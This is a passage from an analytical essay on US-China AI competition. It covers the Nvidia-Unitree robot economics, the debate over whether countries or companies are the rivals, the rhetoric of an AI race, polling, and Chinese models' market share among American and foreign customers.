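The $2,000 has to cover the cost of manufacturing Nvidia's module, and a distributor may take a share. Unitree's $15,300 must cover research, sales and administration. Unitree (2026), an unofficial translation of the company's prospectus, gives a net profit of $40 million on revenue of $236 million in 2025, or about 17%. At that rate Unitree would keep roughly $4,100 from this robot. That rate may not last, since Unitree's net income fell 53% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026).

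The chip and the body are complements. A better chip makes the robot more useful, and cheaper robots bring Nvidia more orders. Both companies gain, although in this case the Chinese manufacturer receives by far the larger share of the money. But the robot's brain is a Chinese model running on an American chip, so the robot doesn't match Hoyos's picture of an American brain in a Chinese body. The American frontier laboratories have no part in the sale.

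Nvidia and Unitree also compete, because both make AI models for robots. On a set of simulated tasks, Unitree reports a success rate of 98.7% for its own model and 97.0% for Nvidia's, GR00T. These are Unitree's figures, and the difference means little because every leading model scores close to 100%. Other American companies may simply lose sales. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists Figure AI and Agility Robotics among Unitree's rivals and expects China to make nearly 70% of the world's humanoids in 2026.

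The two companies' earnings are a poor measure of how much each gains from dealing with the other, because either might have found another partner. If Unitree could buy an equally good Chinese module for $2,500, the $2,000 Nvidia module saves it only $500 per robot. The saving shrinks as Chinese modules become cheaper, and disappears once they cost $2,000. Kharon notes that Unitree wants to build "full-stack domestic infrastructure", so the company apparently hopes to reach that point. It also plans to spend about $279 million from its share sale on AI models, more than three times what it has set aside for a new factory.

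Unitree is also not yet a good example of AI in industry. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, research and education account for 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue, and only about 9% of its sales are for industrial use. China's current strength in factory automation comes from more conventional robots.

### A settled pattern or a stage

BCG raises the most serious objection. It finds that each country is building a stack meant to reduce its dependence on the other, and that the two stacks are becoming incompatible. American frontier models are unavailable in China. State-funded Chinese data centres must use Chinese chips, and China has kept large firms such as ByteDance from deploying high-end American chips even as Washington has allowed more exports. Most software written for Nvidia's chips would need rewriting to run on Huawei's. BCG concludes that companies and governments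 inside the two countries can now barely mix the stacks, though those elsewhere still have some room to do so.

This is overstated for models. American companies run Chinese open-weight models, and BCG itself accepts that such models may still work with either country's hardware, though it expects developers to favour their own country's chips over time. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, although it had done at least part of the training on Nvidia's.

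Greater compatibility wouldn't necessarily bring the industries closer together either. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Huawei's latest Ascend chips are more compatible with Nvidia's software, which makes it easier for Chinese developers to switch from Nvidia. Chips that run the same software are better substitutes for each other, and a Chinese laboratory that can switch easily no longer needs to buy from Nvidia.

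A second difficulty is that China didn't entirely choose its part in the division of labour. Chan describes China as running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and the physical uses of AI, while also pursuing chips and foundation models. Chinese laboratories work hard on efficiency largely because they lack computing power and capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise attributes much of China's focus on deployment to American export controls, and says that China has not abandoned the frontier. In July 2026 the founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu told his employees that the company was still committed to AGI. If shortages produced the division of labour, it may not last once those shortages end.

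The American side of this division isn't fixed either. Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in autonomous driving, and credits Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence with some of the best models for robots. These companies may lack the ability to manufacture on a Chinese scale, which Ball wants the United States to recover. He also thinks the two countries may still race toward the same kind of advanced AI if China comes to see it as decisive or feels threatened by it.

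The best reply is that costs will keep the two industries doing different work, whatever governments want. Caixin's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a commentary, argues that the two countries' strengths don't overlap and that they therefore depend on each other. A digest published with it cites America's diminished manufacturing base and higher costs as obstacles to widespread use of robots. These obstacles are real. Ball expects rebuilding the manufacturing base to take many years, and Cheng quotes an industry source who says that Unitree makes its four-legged robots for less than some competitors charge for comparable ones. China faces a similarly slow task in chipmaking. Analysts at JPMorganChase expect no Chinese competitor to threaten ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, for at least a decade.

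Plentiful electricity should help China in cloud computing and model training, which are supposed to be America's specialities. Rhodium Group regards energy as the main constraint on new data centres outside China. According to Chan, China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, though about 80% of it was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time. Over four years, China has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has.

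For now China lacks the chips to take full advantage of its cheap power. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle. High manufacturing costs could keep the United States out of mass-produced robots for a long time, but whether China stays out of the largest data centres depends much more on export controls and how quickly its factories learn to make advanced chips. Chan cites a report that Chinese chipmakers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. If they succeed, cheap power will help China move into the part of the industry where the United States is strongest.

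## The view that the rivals are companies, not countries

A third group thinks the competitors are companies, and that a company's fiercest rival is often in its own country. They think that people who describe a race and people who describe a division of labour make the same mistake by treating "the United States" and "China" as the parties.

In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?*, AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut (2023) argued that the rivals are companies, not countries. He was writing to complain about a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. One sentence in it described "several efforts" by China to keep its access to advanced chips: smuggling them, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry. Sourbut asked who was meant by "China".

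### Who competes for chips

When chips are scarce, a chip that goes to one company is unavailable to others, wherever they are based. The loss does the most harm when the companies also compete for the same customers. Suppose Google and Microsoft each serve 500 similar customers, and a chip shortage forces Google to turn 50 of them away. Microsoft picks up most of the 50 and may keep them long after Google's chips arrive. Alibaba gains nothing if those customers would never have considered it. The example illustrates why Sourbut thought a small, temporary shortage at one company could be a large gain for its direct competitor. He concluded that Google and Microsoft care much more about each other's chips than about Alibaba's.

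This depends on the two countries' markets being separate, which was a safer assumption in 2023 than it is now that American companies run Chinese models.

Ben Millwood, replying to the post, suggested that American companies might be both closer friends and closer enemies to each other. They work under the same or similar courts, so contracts between them are probably cheaper and more reliable than contracts with Alibaba, but Google still has more to gain from Microsoft's failure than from Alibaba's. Some of the "Chinese" efforts also involved Americans. Nvidia designed chips to sell in China within the letter of the US rules, and Sourbut counted both these sales and the smuggling as American and Chinese actors working together.

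He listed several things the sentence about China could mean, and found something wrong with nearly all of them.

| Possible meaning | Sourbut's assessment |
|---|---|
| The Chinese government made all these efforts | False |
| The government allowed or encouraged them because it will eventually seize the results | A stretch, and the claim about seizure needs its own argument |
| The Chinese economy as a whole made them | Nearer the truth, but economies don't make plans |
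| People and organisations in China made them | Better still |
| Others believe that the government or military made them | Reasonable, if the writer explains that reality is more complicated |
| The government made them, each time citing American provocation | A clear claim, but false here |

The first meaning suggests a single opponent carrying out a plan, while the fourth suggests many buyers, some breaking American law and others obeying it by buying chips under the limit.

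One of the newsletter's writers agreed that the sentence was ambiguous and rewrote it. The new version names Nvidia as the designer of the chip that falls just under the limit, and it no longer attributes the smuggling to "China". The revision also drops a sentence about the two countries' years of competition for chips. This may be an overcorrection, because the new passage also omits investment in Chinese chipmaking, in which the Chinese government has played a large part.

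### What governments control

Stephen Clare, in another reply to Sourbut, agreed that talk of countries hides much internal disagreement, especially when English speakers talk about China. But he thought Sourbut was probably wrong to write that nations were plainly not "meaningful players" in AI development. The US government had imposed export controls that might cripple Chinese AI, and public subsidies for Chinese chip companies might reach $150 billion. Governments also decide what regulations their companies face.

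Clare also noted that the American military and space programme provided much of the early demand for semiconductors. The Taiwanese government invited Morris Chang to start TSMC, now the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, and put up half the initial money. Clare wrote that the US government cares a lot about Alibaba's chips, whatever Google thinks of them.

Clare is right about this, and the two governments' later decisions about Nvidia's H200 and chips for Chinese data centres have strengthened his case. But a government can greatly help or hinder its companies without directing them, so part of Sourbut's point still holds. Clare's examples concern chips, money and regulation, while companies still mostly decide which models to train and what to sell.

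Sourbut thought much of the disagreement depended on how quickly and completely either government could take over the researchers, models and computing power in its territory and use them destructively. If the US government could do this in a month, an OpenAI lead would already be an American lead for military purposes. If it would take years, or if the researchers would quit, adding up a country's laboratories is much less informative. Data on this are hard to find. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI by scaling up models would require.

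A government can, however, benefit from a laboratory without seizing it, by becoming a customer. The Chinese military already buys AI from commercial developers, according to Anthropic, and American defence contractors sell AI to the Pentagon. The view that only companies are rivals explains the competition for customers fairly well, but its weakness is that it leaves out the military worries, which don't depend on whom a developer is trying to beat.

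### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim in a book chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He accuses people in and around the American industry of largely inventing the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to turn it into lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One can reject that story and still think that Alibaba competes with Google, or that the Chinese government wants a strong AI industry.

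Ó hÉigeartaigh also considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). But he disputes the claim that China is already racing for such a decisive lead.

Transformer traces how American companies have used the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Two years later, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans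 behind Chinese competitors.

The argument became more common as legislators took an interest in AI. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year a Meta-funded group ran advertisements about the race, and the group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government's AI Action Plan and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

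Politicians make the same argument. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

Companies with different interests have drawn opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip sales, and Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them. An argument that supports what the speaker already wanted deserves some suspicion, but a company can profit from an accurate warning, and some of the people warning about China no doubt believe what they say. Knowing who benefits from the warning doesn't show what the Chinese government is doing.

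This view also has less independent support than it seems to. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his chapter. The arms-race story is not purely Western, either. According to Transformer, American fears took off in 2017 because China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the arms-race framing as an argument against regulation in both China and the United States.

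### How a false story could come true

Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. American officials who believe in a race would restrict exports and drop rules that might slow their own companies. Chinese officials would see these steps as an attempt to hold their country back, so they would put more money and political authority behind AI. American officials would then take the increase as confirmation that there was a race.

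In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes the middle of this loop. If policymakers assume that one country's gain must be the other's loss, they start to interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive. Over time the suspicion reinforces itself, and anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be conceding an advantage. Xiao also worries that a malfunctioning AI system may look like a deliberate attack, and that officials who already expect hostility will have little time to find out whether it was one.

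Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The theory predicts exactly this effect, but the evidence is a single remark.

Whether a mistaken belief could start a lasting race depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other. Suppose each can race or hold back, and one government values the four outcomes as follows. The numbers are again invented.

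| This government's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability a government gives to the other side holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. A government that puts *p* at 60% will hold back, since 1.8 is more than 1.6. If a misleading report lowers *p* to 40%, it will race, since 1.4 is more than 1.2. Once the other government sees this, it races too, which makes the misleading report accurate and leaves both with 1 when they could have had 3.

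Now suppose that racing while the other side does not brings a decisive advantage and is worth 4 instead of 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so two governments that saw the payoffs this way would race even if nobody had ever called it a race. The claim that rhetoric creates the race is therefore most convincing if one doubts that a side racing alone would gain much.

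Rendall and colleagues give one reason for doubt. A country that rushes to superintelligence may lose control of it, so the payoff from racing alone could be much less than 4, and perhaps less than 3. But officials act on the payoffs they expect, so if they think superintelligence would bring dominance and dismiss the danger of losing control, more careful language about China won't change their choice.

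### Whether talk of a race changes opinions

The first step in the loop, from talk to policy, should be the easiest to test. Researchers could show one group an article that describes AI as a race, show another the same article without the race framing, and ask both how they weigh speed against safety. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this.

The nearest evidence is a survey experiment from the late 2010s, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. GovAI randomly divided 2,000 Americans into four groups. All four read a short introduction, and the first read nothing else. The second also read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The third instead read that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. The fourth read the same warning and that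 AI should serve all of humanity, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking. Everyone then rated two proposals, one to spend more on military AI and one to work hard at cooperating with China, even if that meant some sacrifice.

The only clear effect was that the Musk message reduced agreement with more military spending by 27%. The appeal to stay ahead of China had little effect on views of either spending or cooperation. The Hawking message also had no clear effect, which is a bit odd because it too warned of catastrophic war, so the Musk result would be worth replicating. Most respondents did not see a conflict between more military spending and cooperation. The correlation between their two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on one was almost no help in predicting their view on the other.

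The design also can't isolate the effect of race language, because every group, including the one with no extra message, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment measures the effect of a further message on people who had already read that claim.

Ordinary polls find that Americans want both leadership and safety. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership as high. People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND takes this as a sign that worry about a Chinese lead comes from broader attitudes to China rather than fears about AI in particular.

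In June 2026, 43% of respondents to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The difference between this 43% and the 72% from a year earlier doesn't show that interest collapsed, because the two surveys used different scales.

When polls make people choose between AI safety and national leadership in AI, they tend to choose safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for a coalition of creative organisations, which has an interest in the answer. People in other countries may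 share this preference. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries including China, respondents compared regulations with different features and on average favoured safety over innovation.

So there is little evidence that mentioning China is enough to turn the American public against regulation. If talk of an AI race changes policy, it probably does so through officials, legislators and the companies that lobby them, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on these groups. Companies would surely oppose some of these rules even if China had no AI industry.

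### What Chinese leaders say and do

In public, Chinese leaders mostly talk about cooperation. President Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He called for open-source development, a larger role for the United Nations and AI that always remains under human control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". He didn't name the United States there, but American export controls are an obvious target.

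A speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of a government's private aims. Even at face value, Xi's speech was in some ways competitive. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, announced centres for applying AI with regional groups in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab world, and offered an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. He also celebrated the Shanghai opening of a new international AI organisation that China had proposed. These offers may do a lot of good, but they could also persuade countries to build on Chinese technology, just as the White House hopes to persuade countries to build on American technology.

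Domestic plans are better evidence than speeches, and they only modestly support the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. Transformer notes that the AI Plus initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI. The new five-year plan mentions it only cautiously. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that spread through an economy and that no country wins. American officials have sometimes been much blunter. In 2024, the U.S.-China Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recall.

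Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, which fits the view that the rivals are companies. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. But the Chinese state plans its economy much more actively than Washington plans America's, and it wants these companies to depend less on foreign suppliers. That national aim is the best evidence against the view that the rivals are only companies.

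Ó hÉigeartaigh's supporters can answer that American hostility produced China's drive for self-reliance, which would fit the self-fulfilling story. The timing only partly supports this. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came five years before the Biden administration's sweeping chip controls, so Chinese ambition can't simply be a reaction to them. The controls may still have made self-reliance more urgent, since a Chinese laboratory that can't count on buying Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to want a domestic supplier.

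If the drive were only a response to American restrictions, it should weaken as the restrictions loosen. So far it hasn't, at least for chips, judging by the Chinese restrictions on ByteDance that BCG describes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese officials may reasonably fear that a later American president will cut off the supply again. But it suggests that the Chinese government would go on building its own chip industry for years even if Americans stopped talking about a race.

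## Whether American and Chinese developers sell to the same customers

Sourbut's assumption that American and Chinese companies have separate customers still largely holds in China, where the leading American models are not sold. In the United States and most other countries, they now compete for much of the same work, although American companies still earn most of the revenue.

### Why the competition happens outside China

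Chinese law and American company policy both keep American models out of China. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the general public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm, and the service's answers must uphold "core socialist values". The authorities can block a foreign service that ignores the rules. The measures don't apply to a company that uses a model only for its own internal work, so they alone would not stop American developers from selling to some Chinese businesses.

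American developers turn away Chinese customers. OpenAI has blocked users in China from its API, which lets other software send requests to its models, since July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and began refusing any company majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever it operates.

Chinese developers face no general ban of this kind in the United States, so a better Chinese model can take customers from American developers there, even though a better American model takes few customers from Chinese developers in China.

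American models can also become unavailable outside China. *The Undercut*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5, then one of the most capable American models, offline on June 12, 2026. Access returned on July 1, after 18 days. American companies apparently lost the model too, since the newsletter describes them turning to Chinese models in the meantime. It is hard to tell how much of that shift the suspension caused, because the Chinese laboratory Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released its strong GLM-5.2 model in the same month. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 vetted organisations for 13 days before its public launch on July 9. Neither event would have affected a company running an open-weight model on its own computers, which is a reason to use one even at the same price.

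### Shares of tokens, requests and money

Much of the public evidence on who uses which model comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. OpenRouter now handles about twice that many tokens in a week.

The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reports figures that CNBC obtained on business use of OpenRouter. Chinese models' share of tokens rose from between 6% and 13% in February 2026 to between 57% and 67% in the week of September 14. The range probably reflects where customers are located, since 67% is the figure for companies in developing countries.

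The starting point is doubtful. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites an earlier CNBC report, from July, in which Chinese models had taken more than 30% of traffic every week since February 8, peaking at 46%. The two accounts can't both be right if they describe the same customers in the same weeks. Bloomberg's estimate for American companies in July was higher still, at roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). These sources all agree that the Chinese share rose a great deal in 2026, but disagree about how quickly.

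In the latest figures, for the week of November 16 to 22, Chinese models processed 111.16 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens (53%) and American models 19.21 trillion (9%), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The two countries' figures include only the nine most-used models, six of them Chinese. The other 38% of tokens went to models outside the top nine, so both shares are minimums, and the true American share could be much higher.

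The two sides look closer when measured by requests rather than tokens. In the week beginning October 19, OpenRouter attributed 45.7% of text requests to five Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Qwen, MiniMax and Tencent) and 24% to OpenAI and Anthropic together, a ratio of less than two to one. Among the ten most-used models at about that time, Chinese ones led by more than four to one in tokens. OpenAI had 18.5% of requests but only one model in the top ten, so its customers probably spread their work over many models.

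Customers on OpenRouter appear to spend more on American models than on Chinese ones, although they use the Chinese ones more. CodeSOTA (2026), a website that tracks AI models, estimated spending there in April by multiplying each developer's use by its prices. Adding up its figures by country gives Chinese developers 52% of tokens but 22% of dollars, and American developers 37% of tokens but 78% of dollars. Anthropic alone had 12.3% of tokens and 45.8% of dollars, because its average price was $7.78 per million tokens, compared with $0.31 for DeepSeek.

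A survey of buyers should be more representative than data from OpenRouter, since a company that wants only Claude or ChatGPT has little need for a marketplace. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published such a survey on November 3, 2026, and *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes the method. In September, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 400 American business decision-makers who together controlled over $4 billion of AI spending. Chinese models received 89% of spending on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11% and Qwen 3%, while Meta's Llama, the leading Western open model, had 7%.

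The 89% that made headlines is a share of open models only. Another Chinese article, 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), reports that open models account for 19% of American companies' tokens but only 4% of their spending on models, down from 6% a year earlier. Multiplying 89% by 4% puts the Chinese share of all that model spending at about 3.6%.

Open models' 19% share of tokens is consistent with their 4% share of spending because they are cheaper. Menlo puts their average price at $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. At those prices, 19 million tokens on open models cost $2.47 and 81 million on closed models cost $56.70, so open models account for about 4% of the $59.17 total.

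| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, top nine models only, November 2026 | 53% | 9% |
| Requests on OpenRouter, October 2026 | 46% (five developers) | 24% (OpenAI and Anthropic only) |
| Estimated spending on OpenRouter, April 2026 | 22% | 78% |
| American companies' spending on models, September 2026 | 3.6% | most of the rest |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the website State of AI warns that anyone using Menlo's numbers should mention this. A low figure for open models suits an Anthropic investor, but the survey's other findings, such as a 22.5-fold increase in the use of open models in a year, suit it less.

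The 4% is too low if the 2026 report counts spending the same way as the 2025 report. Menlo Ventures (2025) excluded the revenue of companies that run models for others, such as Amazon's cloud business and Fireworks, from its estimate of the market. Those companies collect much of what customers pay to use open models.

Token counts exaggerate the importance of cheap models and of agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Agents account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Menlo. Request counts treat a one-line question and the analysis of a whole codebase as equal. Spending figures understate how much work cheap models do and leave out free models entirely. OpenRouter also misses developers' direct sales, which are mostly American, and the models that companies run on their own machines, which are mostly Chinese. Nobody has good data on which of these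 omissions is larger.

The shift toward open models looks smaller when measured by customers than by tokens. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending data from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software. In July, 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 29% of tokens in June on Vercel, a service that connects businesses to many models, but only about one in eight enterprise customers was running one in production. By August 22, the token share had reached 62%. A few heavy users can change token shares substantially.

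### A smaller share of a growing market

American developers can lose market share without losing sales. ITPro's *Cheap Chinese AI models could spell trouble for US big tech* cites the consultancy Juniper Research, which found that leading American developers' share of work on OpenRouter had fallen from 70% in 2025 to 30%. Over roughly the same period, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), monthly use of the platform grew from about 21 trillion tokens to more than 380 trillion. Together, these figures imply that the American developers' monthly traffic rose nearly eightfold, from about 15 trillion tokens (70% of 21 trillion) to about 114 trillion (30% of 380 trillion).

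Spending followed the same pattern. Menlo estimates that American companies spent $122.7 billion on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in 2026, and that the three developers' share of business AI spending rose from 50% to 69%. So far, American developers have grown very fast despite the availability of Chinese models.

Chinese models could still be substitutes for American ones, because the test is what American developers would have sold without them. American developers' pricing suggests that they are under competitive pressure. In the same September week, OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than its predecessor, according to Exame. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, so the cuts can't all be attributed to Chinese models. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026),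 one interviewee expected American companies to win customers back by responding competitively. Another, Gordner of the start-up Comment.io, thought that they might have to raise prices instead as they prepared to go public.

American and Chinese models now differ little in quality on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical engineering work, Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic reports 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, though they used somewhat different settings. NIST, the US standards institute, judged in July that GLM-5.2 was comparable to an American system released six months earlier. Even so, customers pay a premium for American models on demanding work. Writing software is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, and *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 takes 22% of it. Kimi K3.1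 Pro comes second with 10.1%. Chinese models are thus more than a cheap option for simple tasks and also compete for some of the best-paid work.

### Three American customers

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, makes AI assistants. Its bill for Anthropic's Claude had grown past its payroll, and in June 2026 it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4. 凤凰网科技 reports that Lindy's costs fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses, so for Lindy the two models were almost perfect substitutes. Lindy runs DeepSeek V4 through a service called Atlas Cloud and pays for computing, not for a licence, so DeepSeek apparently receives nothing. For every $100 Lindy used to spend on Claude, Anthropic loses $100, Lindy saves about $95 and Atlas Cloud receives about $5.

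According to Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms* (2026), DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said that the food delivery company gives "lower-level work" to the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 and keeps Anthropic's Fable for "the hardest work". He said the combination was cheaper and much better than the company's earlier setup, which used only Anthropic's models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes the same split at other companies, which use cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service.

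DoorDash uses Kimi and Fable together, but they are complements only if cheap help with the easy work leads it to buy more from Anthropic. Suppose a project has 90 easy steps and 10 hard ones, and Anthropic charges $1 for each step, or $100 in total. If Kimi does the easy steps for 5 cents each, the project costs $14.50 and Anthropic receives $10. Anthropic then breaks even only if the company runs ten times as many projects. If the company kept its total budget at $100, it could run just under seven, and Anthropic would receive $69. Kimi would be a complement to Fable only if the company responded to the lower costs by raising its total AI budget by more than about 45%. Some companies may do that, but 凤凰网科技 reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending by nearly half after making Chinese models its engineers' default, even as its token use kept growing.

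Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, took Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further for programming and released the result as Composer 2. Fireworks, an American company, supplied the computing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to Cursor but also compete with its programming tool, so having its own model makes Cursor less dependent on its rivals. Kimi is a substitute for their models and a complement to Cursor's engineering and Fireworks' computers. Whether Moonshot gains depends on its licence and any agreement with Fireworks. Cursor is unusual, since only 10% of AI developers in Menlo's survey trained existing models further, and most of those relied on outside partners.

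### Who earns money from Chinese models

These cases resemble the earlier example of an invented software firm, whose switch to a Chinese model moved money from one American company to others. A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers miss out on much of the revenue from their own models. Menlo puts the use of open models at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At $0.13 per million tokens, that is about $380 million a month, or $4.5 billion a year. If Kimi and DeepSeek receive the 76% of spending that the survey found, customers pay about $3.4 billion a year to use them. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in August and DeepSeek's reached $1 billion at the end of September, and both figures include sales in China. More than $1 billion a year would then go to other companies that run the models. The inputs come from different dates and perhaps different groups of customers,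 so the estimate is rough.

Moonshot is trying to collect more of the money that other companies make by selling access to its models. Since releasing Kimi K3 in July, it has required companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates had revenue above $20 million over 12 months. The large American clouds earn far more than that, so they can no longer offer every Chinese open-weight model without negotiating. If the new licence works, more of the money that customers shift from American laboratories to Chinese models will leave the United States.

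DeepSeek may also have room to charge more. It raised the prices of its newest flagship models significantly in mid-August, and its V4.1 Flash still led the OpenRouter ranking in October, with use up 60% in a week, according to Global Times. V4.1 Flash still cost only $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours, while Anthropic charged $40 for Fable 5.2 in November.

As in the invented example, American cloud companies can lose more in rent from the laboratories than they earn by hosting cheap models. Juniper Research calls the shift to cheaper models an "existential risk" to the financing of American data centres. The big technology companies and their partners have borrowed heavily to build the data centres and expect to repay the debt with revenue from running models. Menlo's figures show that this revenue is rising, which makes Juniper's warning less convincing. But lenders care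 about revenue years from now, and prices could fall much further by then.

### Customers in other countries

Companies in developing countries use Chinese models more than American companies do. Exame's 67% figure covers the "Global South", a group of 82 countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that entrepreneurs and governments from Lagos to São Paulo would look to Chinese AI first when they wanted cheap, open models. He worries that countries that build on Chinese AI will be drawn into China's technological sphere and eventually align with China politically.

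American developers probably lose less business than one would expect from the 67% figure. When a Kenyan start-up that could never have afforded Claude adopts DeepSeek, Anthropic loses no revenue. The start-up may become a valuable customer later, but it could easily switch to an American model then. Remler's concern therefore applies better to countries that also buy Chinese data centres and chips.

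Europe has its own supplier in Mistral, a Paris company that publishes many of its models as open weights. According to JDN, it accounted for barely 0.6% of OpenRouter's tokens over a year and never reached a monthly top five. It had 2% of requests in the week of October 19. Like OpenAI, Mistral also sells directly to companies. OpenRouter doesn't record those sales, so Mistral is probably more important in Europe than its OpenRouter share would suggest.

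Chinese open-weight models may threaten Mistral more than they threaten OpenAI. A European company that wants to avoid depending on an American service can download either a Mistral model or a Qwen model and run it on computers in Europe, so its data stays there. Mistral then has to compete with a model that may cost nothing to license and whose developer can recover the expense elsewhere. Alibaba, for instance, gives away Qwen and earns money from its cloud business. The customer gains whichever model it chooses, as American application firms do.

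### Distillation

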